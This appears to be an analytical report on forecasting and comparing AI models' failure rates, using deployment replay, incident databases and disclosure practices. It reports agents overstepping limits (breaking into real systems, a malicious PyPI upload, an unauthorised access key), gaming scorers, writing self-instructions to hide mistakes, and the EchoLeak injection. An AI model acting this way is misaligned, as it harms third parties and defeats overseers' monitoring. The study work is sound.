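The first two measurements use the same model and test environment, so a difference between them comes from the conversations. The last two use the same model and kind of conversation, so a difference between them comes from the test environment.

The two errors multiply and can cancel. If the three rates are 10, 20 and 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the forecast looks perfect only because the change in conversations and the artificial environment each caused a twofold error, in opposite directions.

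The test environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. If it had been perfect, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed.

That helps forecasting, because engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what users will do. But it complicates the idea that replay isolates a property of the model. GPT-5.4 behaved very differently in two settings on the same kind of conversation, so its propensity depends on the tools and software around it as well as on the user's words.

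The same problem arises when a company tests the model without its usual safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), for example, estimates from replay that about 0.056% of the model's replies might break OpenAI's rules on harassment. OpenAI expects a lower rate in the real product, which has other safeguards. Incident databases record failures of the whole product, so a model's replay rate may not match their records even if both are accurate.

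Comparing the two sets of openings on the same model also gives a rare direct estimate of how much changes in use affect failure rates. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, swapping one set for the other changed no category's failure rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. However, the conversations were only a few months apart and came from the same product.

Other groups of users may differ more. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compares English prompts from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of prompts have the same distribution, random samples scored 0.96, earlier and later prompts scored 0.54, and prompts from different places,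 such as California, Paris and Tokyo, scored only 0.05. The scale measures how similar the texts are, not how likely they are to cause failures. Still, a model's standardised rate on one country's conversations may not apply to another's.

Failure rates also change while the same model is in use. Williams and colleagues found that the median variation within a single model's time in use was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes in user behaviour were not the only possible cause, because OpenAI was updating its standing instructions to the models during these periods. An analyst who compared one week of an old model with one week of a new one could easily mistake this variation for a difference between the models.

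### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they act on files and websites that may have changed since the original task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the responses of the agent's tools. To make these realistic, they gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to some online services.

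They tested how realistic the simulated runs were by showing GPT-5.4 a real run and a simulated one and asking it to pick the real one. Without the extra information, GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of the information, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the same as guessing.

OpenAI later used deployment simulation for GPT-5.6, on both ChatGPT conversations and its own staff's tasks. The test of GPT-6 Astra is especially useful for separating model from user, because OpenAI replayed the same 54,218 employee coding tasks with both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The grader flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or switching off monitoring, in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's. Differences between users can't explain this gap, and chance is very unlikely to.

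The grader is a more serious concern because it judged misbehaviour from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the grader caught Astra's severe actions only about half as often as Sol's, the two models might take such actions equally often. OpenAI's other tests suggest that many highly destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning, which makes such a large difference in detection less likely. The result is good evidence that Astra is safer on these tasks, but the true difference could be smaller than the number of flags suggests.

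A grader's errors can also affect two models unequally. When OpenAI replayed conversations with GPT-5.5, made-up facts seemed to have become more common. The company suspects that removing personal details from the conversations caused false alarms, which may have affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to different degrees.

Replay is also supposed to reduce the risk that a model recognises a test and behaves better than usual. This worked well for ordinary chats. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of runs from conventional tests. Replay worked less well for Astra's coding tasks, where the model's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models.

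OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model showed awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. Those tasks therefore don't fully explain the difference, but Astra may sometimes have recognised a test without mentioning it.

### A version that outsiders can run

Companies rarely share private conversations, so an outside analyst can't repeat these tests exactly. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used public conversations from WildChat instead. They replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models, graded the replies for 19 kinds of failure, and compared the failure rates with those in real use.

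The estimates were better than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. For the three most recent models, the average error was a factor of roughly 3, and 95% of all estimates were within a factor of 11. In a similar analysis, Williams and colleagues found an average error of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.1 also engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat prompts as in real use, even though the models in the original conversations predate that behaviour.

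These errors only partly cancel when an analyst compares two models. Williams and colleagues found that WildChat identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to spot a large difference between models, but should be wary of a small one.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When the grader couldn't see it, Sheahan and Carroll's average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The increase was largest for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

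Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for failures connected with agents. Sheahan and Carroll put six categories in this group, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done. The errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest, though a few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, since many of the estimates were within a factor of 11. One would still expect WildChat data to give weaker predictions here, because about two thirds of the conversations had no more than two messages from the user, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

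Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't normally test their rivals' models on their own private data. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented, high-stakes scenarios. Eleven models appeared in both sets of results, and the two methods put 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order.

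The agreement between everyday requests and staged emergencies is surprisingly close. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also matters in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may instead depend heavily on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or failing to follow instructions. The ranking would then show which models are better made, but not which would be safest in an emergency.

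An OpenAI model may be biased when judging OpenAI's products. Repeating the judging with OpenAI's o3 changed the order of only 5 of the 105 pairs, but two models from one company could share a bias. The agreement with Petri is more reassuring, because another company designed that test.

### What one replayed reply leaves out

In a replay, the new model continues a conversation that another model helped to create. Suppose a user spent six messages planning a fraud, and the old model agreed to help at the second. A more cautious model would have refused then, and the user might have given up. The replay may instead start the new model at the sixth message, after several helpful replies that appear to be its own. If the new model goes along with the plan, the test records a failure that would rarely have happened in real use.

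Conversely, a less cautious model might lead people into dangerous conversations that the old model would have stopped, and the old model's records contain no such conversations to replay. In both cases, replaying the old inputs makes the two models look more similar than they are.

The effect seems to have been limited for GPT-5.4. The openings from its conversations contained its own earlier replies, so the comparison with GPT-5.2's openings measured this effect together with any change in users. Their combined effect never exceeded a factor of about 2.5. The effect of earlier replies could be larger between companies whose models behave less alike.

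Users also adapt to a new model, as they did when they moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and its new abilities will attract requests that nobody sent to the old one. Hostile users probably adapt most, because they keep rewriting a request until it works. Old records contain the attacks that people tried on the old model, so they may make its replacement look safer than it is. For example, OpenAI's earlier models did worse than Astra on one set of attacks, as the company expected, partly because those attacks were designed to defeat the earlier models.

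Finally, deployment simulation tests a single reply, although some harms require several replies. Suppose a chatbot does serious damage only if it gives in three times in a row. If one model gives in 10% of the time and another 20%, a test of one reply shows a twofold difference. But the chance of giving in three times is 0.1% for the first model and 0.8% for the second, an eightfold difference.

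Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But their graders labelled only the final reply, both in the simulations and in the real conversations used to check them. The forecasts could therefore closely match the rates measured in real conversations even if both missed harm that built up over many replies. If a chatbot gradually encouraged someone's delusion, but no single reply was bad enough for the grader to flag, neither the forecast nor the check after release would count it.

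## The view that many failures cannot be divided between user and model

Replay holds the user's words constant, but in a long conversation the model's earlier replies have influenced those words. A person who mentions feeling hopeless may say much more after a sympathetic reply, or drop the subject after a curt one. By the fiftieth message, most of what the user types responds to something the model wrote. On this view, the resulting harm cannot be divided between user and model, just as a rectangle's area cannot be divided between its width and its length.

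The same difficulty arises with single replies whenever a new model is worse at the kind of request that is becoming more common.

### Two changes at once

Suppose a company replaces its chatbot's model in a year when its user base also changes. An analyst measures how often each model fails with each group of users, perhaps by replaying conversations from both years through both models. The failures per 100,000 conversations are:

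| | Old users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10 | 30 |
| New model | 20 | 80 |

The actual rate rose by 70, from 10 to 80. To find how much of that rise came from the model, the analyst can start with the old model and old users and swap in the new model first. The rate goes from 10 to 20, so the model accounts for 10 and the new users for the other 60. But the analyst could just as well swap in the new users first, which takes the rate from 10 to 30. Swapping in the new model then takes it from 30 to 80, so the model accounts for 50. Either figure can be quoted truthfully, so a company defending its model could choose 10 and a critic could choose 50.

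Better data would not settle how much of the rise is due to the model. Suppose both models fail in 5 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, but with people in acute distress the old model fails in 505 per 100,000 and the new one in 1,505. If such conversations make up 1% of the old users' total and 5% of the new users', the four rates match the table. An analyst with these figures would know every propensity and the whole context mix, but the model's part in the rise could still be either 10 or 50 per 100,000.

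The ambiguity comes from an *interaction*, an effect that appears only when both changes are present. The new model alone adds 10 and the new users alone add 20, so the remaining 40 of the 70 require both.

Averaging is one way to divide such failures. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings by averaging what each member adds over every order in which the members could have joined. Here the model adds 10 or 50, depending on the order, for an average of 30, and the users add 60 or 20, for an average of 40. The two shares add up to 70, and the method treats both sides alike. With only two factors, it amounts to splitting the interaction equally between them.

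But the data don't show that half of the interaction belongs to each side. An analyst could also divide the 40 in proportion to the separate effects of 10 and 20, which would attribute about 23 of the total rise to the model and about 47 to the users. The Shapley split is a convention for dividing the rise, and it adds no information about the model beyond the four rates.

Even the size of the interaction depends on how the analyst measures it. If the last rate were 60 instead of 80, the new model would double the failure rate for both groups of users, and the new users would triple it for both models. An analyst comparing ratios would then see no interaction, but one counting failures would still attribute either 10 or 30 to the model, depending on whether they counted the change in model or the change in users first.

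### Would another model have failed here?

The order matters only for dividing up the rise. Changing the model would still have a definite effect. If the company went back to the old model and kept today's users, failures would drop from 80 to 30 per 100,000. If it could bring back the old users and keep the new model, they would drop from 80 to 20. The two reductions, 50 and 60, add up to more than the total rise because either change would remove the 40 failures that need both the new model and today's users.

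It can make sense to say that another model would have failed less often, even when it makes no sense to say that the model caused 43% of the rise. The analyst has to name the other model and the context. In the example, the new model fails about three times as often as the old one with people in acute distress and no more often with anyone else. This comparison of propensities doesn't require dividing the failures between user and model.

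Long conversations make this harder to answer, because the other model might never have faced the situation in the fiftieth message. An analyst can still compare how often each model's conversations end in harm when they start with the same kind of person and the same first message. A randomised release could measure this, as could simulated users if they behaved realistically. The result would include each model's influence on what people went on to say, so it would be a propensity for whole conversations rather than single replies.

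### Does "use-related" clear the model?

Incident databases rarely contain the data for such comparisons, so researchers often label each case with what seems to have gone wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, labelled 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC in which they judged a generative system to be at fault. They found use-related failures in 301 (60%) of them.

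Two of the researchers coded the incidents independently, after practising together on a tenth of them, and settled disagreements by discussion. They looked for the technical or human problem that contributed most directly to the harm, and could give an incident as many labels as applied. If a report was unclear about whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, they coded the incident as if that decision had been wrong.

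| Type of failure | Incidents | Most common form |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Invented facts (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with data collection (86) |
| Release | 9 | Uses the developer did not anticipate (6) |

A use-related label does not rule out a model failure, because the same incident can also have a technical cause. In cases where lawyers submitted precedents to courts that a chatbot had invented, Li and colleagues recorded both an invented fact and improper use, and described both as necessary for the harm.

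Malicious use doesn't rule out a model failure either. If a fraudster asks two models for a fake video and one refuses, only the other can appear in the database. Every such incident therefore involves a system that produced what the person wanted. Yet Li and colleagues recorded a failure of safety guardrails in just 13 incidents, and weakness against adversarial prompts in 19. One likely reason is that many of the tools had no guardrails. Where the researchers could identify the tool behind non-consensual sexual images, it was built on an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion.

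In other cases, it would be unreasonable to expect the model to refuse. A voice-cloning system cannot detect from an ordinary sentence that someone will use the recording to help deceive a bank. To judge how much the model contributed, an analyst would have to know whether comparable systems would have refused the same request, and news reports seldom include this information.

The 60% also depends on which incidents reach the news. Malicious use was the most common failure for every kind of output except text, and 280 of the 499 incidents involved images, video, audio or a mixture. Li and colleagues warn that deepfakes may be overrepresented because they are sensational, and they describe their results as strictly correlative. The figure is good evidence of what people report, but it does not measure how many failures a better model would have prevented.

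Most of the blame can fall on the technology when incidents are coded with a different question. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) examined 214 workplace incidents from the AI Incident Database. They had GPT-5 read the news reports and judge whether the AI had shown an unwanted trait, such as being too imaginative, and whether the incident would still have happened if the AI had shown the opposite trait. They blamed the AI's traits if the answer to the second question was no and surveyed workers preferred the opposite trait. By this test, the wrong traits caused 179 of the incidents, or 84%.

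The question is counterfactual, but its wording makes it easy to blame the AI. The most common complaint was that a system was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise", and few errors would have occurred if the AI had been precise. GPT-5 did not have to consider whether a more careful worker would have prevented the harm.

De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues also attribute 74% of the cases of trait mismatch to developers, although their own counts, 293 out of 378, come to 78%. These developers were 197 people surveyed about which traits they would prefer, not the people who built the systems involved. Neither study's percentage measures the model's share of failures. The two results differ partly because one sample contains many deepfakes and the other covers only work, but the choice of question clearly matters too.

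### What a single case needs

A detailed investigation of one failure can explain more than a label does. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* distinguishes three kinds of cause. System factors, such as training data and standing instructions, are in place before anyone uses the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent comes across. Cognitive errors are the visible mistakes that follow, such as overlooking a warning or carrying out a sound plan badly. The user's part falls mostly under contextual factors, perhaps through an ambiguous instruction.

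To tell these causes apart, investigators need a full log of inputs, outputs and written reasoning, documentation for the exact version of the system, and records of what each tool did. They also need the original settings and access to the same model to rerun the incident. Some of this evidence disappears quickly. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its policies. Some approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing.

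The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot is hard to diagnose without such records. Researchers discovered in 2025 that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data, even if the user did nothing. Public accounts make clear that the instructions came from an attacker, but not whether Copilot mistook them for a request from the user or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These would be different faults, and a fix for one might not work for the other.

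Even with full records, the three categories can overlap. For example, an agent's reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour in training, is part of the system but also expresses the goal of the task. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends choosing whichever classification best helps to find a remedy. An investigation can therefore find a remedy without dividing the blame between user and model.

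Who acted is often much easier to establish than why. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of autonomous AI incidents, therefore rates the two separately. Of the 16 entries in its comparison, 13 are rated high confidence that an AI agent performed the actions, but only one, an economic experiment on pricing, is rated high confidence for the explanation. The study excludes cases in which a human directed the misuse, so its list can't show how often users are responsible.

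The break-in at Hugging Face is a good example. Nobody disputes that OpenAI's agents did it, but Lemieux and Abouzeid recount three explanations of why. Hugging Face's investigators concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. METR, an independent evaluation group, found that agents most often joined in to learn about the scoring system, in the hope of tricking it. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the right answer but assumed in their reasoning that the scorer also required a particular method.

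An agent attacked a matplotlib maintainer in a blog post, but Lemieux and Abouzeid have low confidence even that it acted autonomously. The agent's published instructions don't rule out human involvement.

### Anthropic's revised explanation

Explanations can change even when investigators have nearly all the evidence they could want. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

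Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) The models had false information about their surroundings, and their written reasoning suggested that they believed it. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognising that the target was real.

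In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a deeper analysis was under way. In September it published a revised explanation and reported a fourth incident. The company still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet. But it now also blames two faults in its models: biased reasoning, or interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a task.

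Several experiments led to the change. Investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one item at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the items to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions.

The investigators also edited the record at the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, adding stronger signs that the internet was real, and let the model continue. It then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still acted outside the test environment in about 45%, the same as before. A false belief therefore can't fully explain what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that the server was on the public internet made it abandon the original plan, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

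The instructions made more difference with Claude Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as a real company. When investigators reran the model from a point in the attack, it interacted with the company's systems in about 69% of runs. A banner prohibiting access cut this to about 23%, and most of the remaining interactions only read data. An explicit prohibition in the instructions cut it to zero. The original prompt had not said which systems were off limits. Better instructions would probably have prevented this incident, but a more cautious model might also have prevented it under the original prompt.

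Chance also played a part. The research model's decision to stop had seemed encouraging in July, but when investigators reran up to ten actions from that point, the model stopped in only 5.5% of runs. If every ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would reach an even chance of having stopped after about 120 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely. A single incident record shows only one of the ways the same model might have behaved in the same situation.

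To find out whether other models would have done the same, Anthropic gave nine models the recorded events up to a critical moment and looked at each one's next step. These are the shares of runs in which three of them did not go ahead with the attack:

| Model | Record of the Mythos 5 incident | Record of the research model incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | about 23% | about 38% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | close to 0% |
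| Mythos 5.1 | about 85% | about 75% |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Mythos 5 in the first situation and worse in the second. The interaction is stronger here than in the invented example, where the new model was worse with both groups of users. As with the invented models A and C, the ranking depends on which situations matter.

Like OpenAI's challenging prompts, the comparison is biased against the original models, because Anthropic chose moments just before one of them did something harmful. The other models also had to continue from actions they had not taken, and Anthropic cautions that such results may not reliably indicate how those models would behave.

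Anthropic therefore also ran similar exercises from the beginning in a simulated environment. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were right when they concluded that the environment was fake. Still, a gap this large probably reflects a real difference between the models on this kind of task.

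Lemieux and Abouzeid point out that only the explanation changed in these revisions, while the evidence that Claude had carried out the attacks remained solid. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on their stated beliefs. The company wrote both explanations, and METR has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

### The misuse defence in court

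Courts also deal with harms that involve both a user and a model, but the question can be whether the product was defective rather than how to divide the failure between the two. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT advised their son on how to end his life (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Their legal team argues that a defective design made the product unsafe for ordinary consumers and minors.

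According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times more than Adam did and discouraged him from confiding in his family. It also kept asking follow-up questions while the self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so its account reflects one side of the case.

OpenAI responded that Adam had misused the product. In its filing, quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*, it cited policies that "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm". The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". The case was before the California Superior Court in San Francisco when Carrier Management (2025) reported this exchange in December. The claims were wrongful death, product liability and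 negligence.

A user's breach of the terms may matter to a court, but it does not show how likely ChatGPT was to give a harmful answer. If two chatbots had identical terms, the same user would break them with either, even if one steered people towards help and the other encouraged them to harm themselves.

The court has to decide whether a defect in OpenAI's chatbot or carelessness by the company contributed to one death, while an analyst wants to know how often different models fail. OpenAI could lose the case with the safest chatbot on the market, or win it with the least safe, because the outcome depends on what the family can prove about their son's death, such as whether the chatbot's replies contributed to it and whether a feasible design change would have prevented it.

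Using the company's terms to label incident data would also put people in crisis in the same category as fraudsters and malware writers. An analyst who then excluded misuse in order to judge the model fairly would throw out some of the conversations in which a safe answer matters most.

Adam's chat logs could provide evidence for both the court and the analyst. But replaying the end of the conversation with another model would not show whether a conversation with that model would have reached that point.

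## How far selective reporting distorts the comparison

The public knows about Adam Raine's conversations with ChatGPT because his parents sued. Most harmful conversations never reach a court or a newspaper, so incident data cover only a small share of them. If one model's failures are three times as likely to come to light as another's, the ratio of their incident counts is off by a factor of three.

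Analysts disagree about whether such biases cancel. Mengesha and colleagues trust trends more than levels because a constant bias cancels when they compare two periods. Disproportionality analysis relies instead on the assumption that attention to a model raises the reporting of all its failures by the same factor. Supporters of replay avoid the problem by not using reports. The evidence on who reports failures, and why, mostly suggests that the biases are not stable.

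### Who adds cases to the databases

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 articles attached to them. Each incident had between one and 58 articles. The number of articles was originally meant to indicate how much interest an incident had attracted, but a single prolific submitter often supplies many of them. One such submitter told the researchers that they stopped searching when new articles no longer added anything interesting, or when they ran out of time. An analyst who gave more weight to incidents with more articles would therefore partly be measuring how long one submitter kept searching. Richards and colleagues decided not to treat the number as a key factor in their analysis.

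A few people also influence which incidents are recorded. Seven entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues warn that this concentration may reflect the choices of a small team of editors, who submitted many of the articles.

Journalists prefer surprising or controversial stories, and almost all the articles in the database are in English. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A model used mainly in Indonesia could therefore fail as often as an American one but have far fewer recorded incidents.

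Some failures reach the database but can't be traced to a model. In 9.4% of the incidents that Richards and colleagues studied, neither the developer nor the deployer was known, and 80% of those involved deepfakes. Unlike a crashed Tesla, a fake video usually has nothing on it that identifies the company whose model made it. Counts by developer are therefore probably too low for image and voice generators, even when journalists cover the harm thoroughly.

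Users can't report failures they don't notice. OpenAI had AI judges examine conversations in which the user's mood got worse. Those conversations were roughly twice as likely as others to contain violations of the company's rules for its models, so visible annoyance is a useful clue. But users apparently couldn't notice some of the faults the judges found. A model that invents plausible sources may attract fewer complaints than one that insults people, even if it fails more often.

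### Legal reasons to keep quiet

AI companies could fill many of these gaps, but they report fewer than 2% of incidents themselves. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes this to legal risk. People who sue for damages have to show that they were harmed, and their lawyers may be able to obtain incident records, which document harms and their causes, through discovery. The companies that understand a failure best therefore have a strong reason not to write it down.

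The legal risk has grown recently. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 other lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor says that instead of incident reports, many companies collect user complaints, bug reports and lists of model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident".

McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that companies have incentives to avoid creating incident records, but does not measure how many they avoid creating. If the argument is right, the bias probably differs between models. A company facing several lawsuits over self-harm has more reason than its rivals to avoid documenting further cases, so it could be least likely to report the failures that matter most.

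Companies' financial filings also suggest that they differ widely in openness. US law requires listed companies to disclose risks that would matter to investors. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings had mentioned the relevant type of AI risk before each incident began. Tesla's filings had done so for 93% of its incidents and Meta's for 41%, but Apple's for only 17% (12 of 72) and Amazon's for 5% (8 of 150). The filings contain general warnings rather than reports of failures, and a single incident may be too small to matter to Amazon's investors. Still, a comparison of companies based on these filings would reflect their disclosure habits more than their AI.

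### The cases that developers publish

Some developers now publish accounts of their own models' misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, came with six reports of "unexpected or concerning model behavior":

- An unreleased model inserted instructions into the summaries it used to continue its work, including one to disregard its normal constraints.
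- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote summaries that told it to hide mistakes from users.
- A model searching for earnings figures used an exposed access key without permission, then made up the figures when it still couldn't find them.
- A model uploaded its own file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source.
- Agents used an internal software repository as a message board.
- Agents working together shared files through a public website, although their task allowed only local files.

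ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI also said the six cases did not cover all the problems it knew about or reflect their full range or severity.

An earlier decision by OpenAI shows how selective reporting can happen. Its agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and Reuters reported in September that OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared".

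Leaving out repeats makes sense for telling researchers about new kinds of behaviour. But it means the number of published cases can't be used to measure frequency, because a fault that occurs a thousand times may appear only once. The volunteer who stopped looking when articles contained nothing new followed much the same rule.

Developers also differ in when they publish incidents. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software package repository RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI have reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and the industry has no common standard for what to disclose. A developer with many published cases may have worse models, better monitoring or a more open disclosure policy.

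One of OpenAI's six reports does include rates. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, OpenAI detected instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, about eight times the 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. A count of cases would suggest no difference, because one of the six reports concerns summaries by Sol and another concerns those by an unreleased model from the Astra family. The rates are far more informative, although they come from training rather than ordinary use, and comparing them assumes that the monitoring was equally good at catching the behaviour in both models.

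Even a developer that wants to disclose every incident can disclose only those it finds. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Anthropic's first scan of its test records missed one of the four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems. At OpenAI, a monitor covering 20% of samples took six weeks to detect the instructions in Sol's summaries.

Outside testing can remove the developer's choice of what to publish. Among the incidents that Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, only those from an evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute came with the number of runs. The institute ran 122 tests of hacking ability with internet access. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35, so Mythos 5's rate per run was about seven times as high.

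This is a much better comparison than a count of published cases, but all 19 actions came from ten runs, so a few bad runs could account for much of the difference. Some prompts were also misconfigured, and the institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often either model would take such actions in ordinary use.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

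If two databases collect incidents separately, the overlap between them suggests how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use this idea, called *capture-recapture*, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one database has 60 incidents, another has 50, and 20 appear in both. The first database contains 20 of the 50 incidents in the second, or 40%. If the second database is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should also contain about 40% of the total, so the total is about 60/0.4 = 150. The two databases hold 90 different incidents, which leaves about 60 that are in neither.

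The calculation assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. This is doubtful for AI incidents because the main databases all rely on media coverage, so a widely reported incident will probably appear in all of them. Such incidents increase the overlap and make the estimate too low. If the true total were 300, two independent databases of these sizes would share about 10 incidents. If shared news sources doubled that to 20, the estimate would fall to 150.

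The estimate can also be too high. If the analyst failed to recognise five of the 20 shared incidents as the same event, it would rise to 60 × 50/15 = 200. The overlap would also be too small if each database deliberately excluded the other's cases. But for databases built on the same news, the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

In a better pair of sources, incidents would come to light by different routes, such as newspaper reports and complaints to a regulator. Posts on X, like those collected by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, might also help, though journalists often pick up stories from viral posts.

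An analyst who only wants to compare two models can tolerate some of this error, because the ratio between their estimates is still right if shared coverage halves both. But the ratio is wrong if one model's failures tend to become worldwide stories while the other's tend to appear in a single local paper.

Comparing databases cannot reveal failures that had no chance of entering either one. If a chatbot gives someone bad medical advice and nobody connects it to the illness that follows, neither database will include the case. The estimate of 150 therefore covers only incidents that could have made the news, which may be a tiny fraction of all failures.

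### Bounds on the true ratio

Another approach is to choose a plausible range for the reporting probability and work out every conclusion the data would then allow. The economist Charles Manski developed this method, known as *partial identification*. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest using it on incident databases, which over-represent highly visible events.

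The invented models A and B had 10 and 2.2 expected reports, a ratio of about 4.5. Suppose an analyst believes only that each model's reporting probability is somewhere between 1% and 10%. Dividing the reports by the reporting probability gives the number of failures:

| Reporting probability for A | Reporting probability for B | A's failures | B's failures | Ratio of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
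| 10% | 1% | 100 | 220 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 2% (the values in the example) | 200 | 110 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 5% | 200 | 44 | 4.5 |
| 1% | 10% | 1,000 | 22 | 45 |

The true ratio could be anything from 0.45 to 45, so the analyst can't tell which model had more failures. With this range of reporting probabilities, the observed ratio would have to exceed 10 to show which did. These bounds also treat the expected number of reports as known, so chance adds further uncertainty.

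The main problem for the comparison is how much the two models' reporting probabilities could differ, not how many failures go unreported. If exactly 1% of each model's failures came to light, the ratio of reported failures would still match the true ratio. Srivastava and Sah note that the bounds widen as the share of unreported incidents grows, which is a sensible warning when nothing is known about the missing cases. But if the analyst could show that A's failures were between one and three times as likely to come to light as B's, the range for the ratio of A's failures to B's would shrink to between 1.5 and 4.5, which would mean A had more failures.

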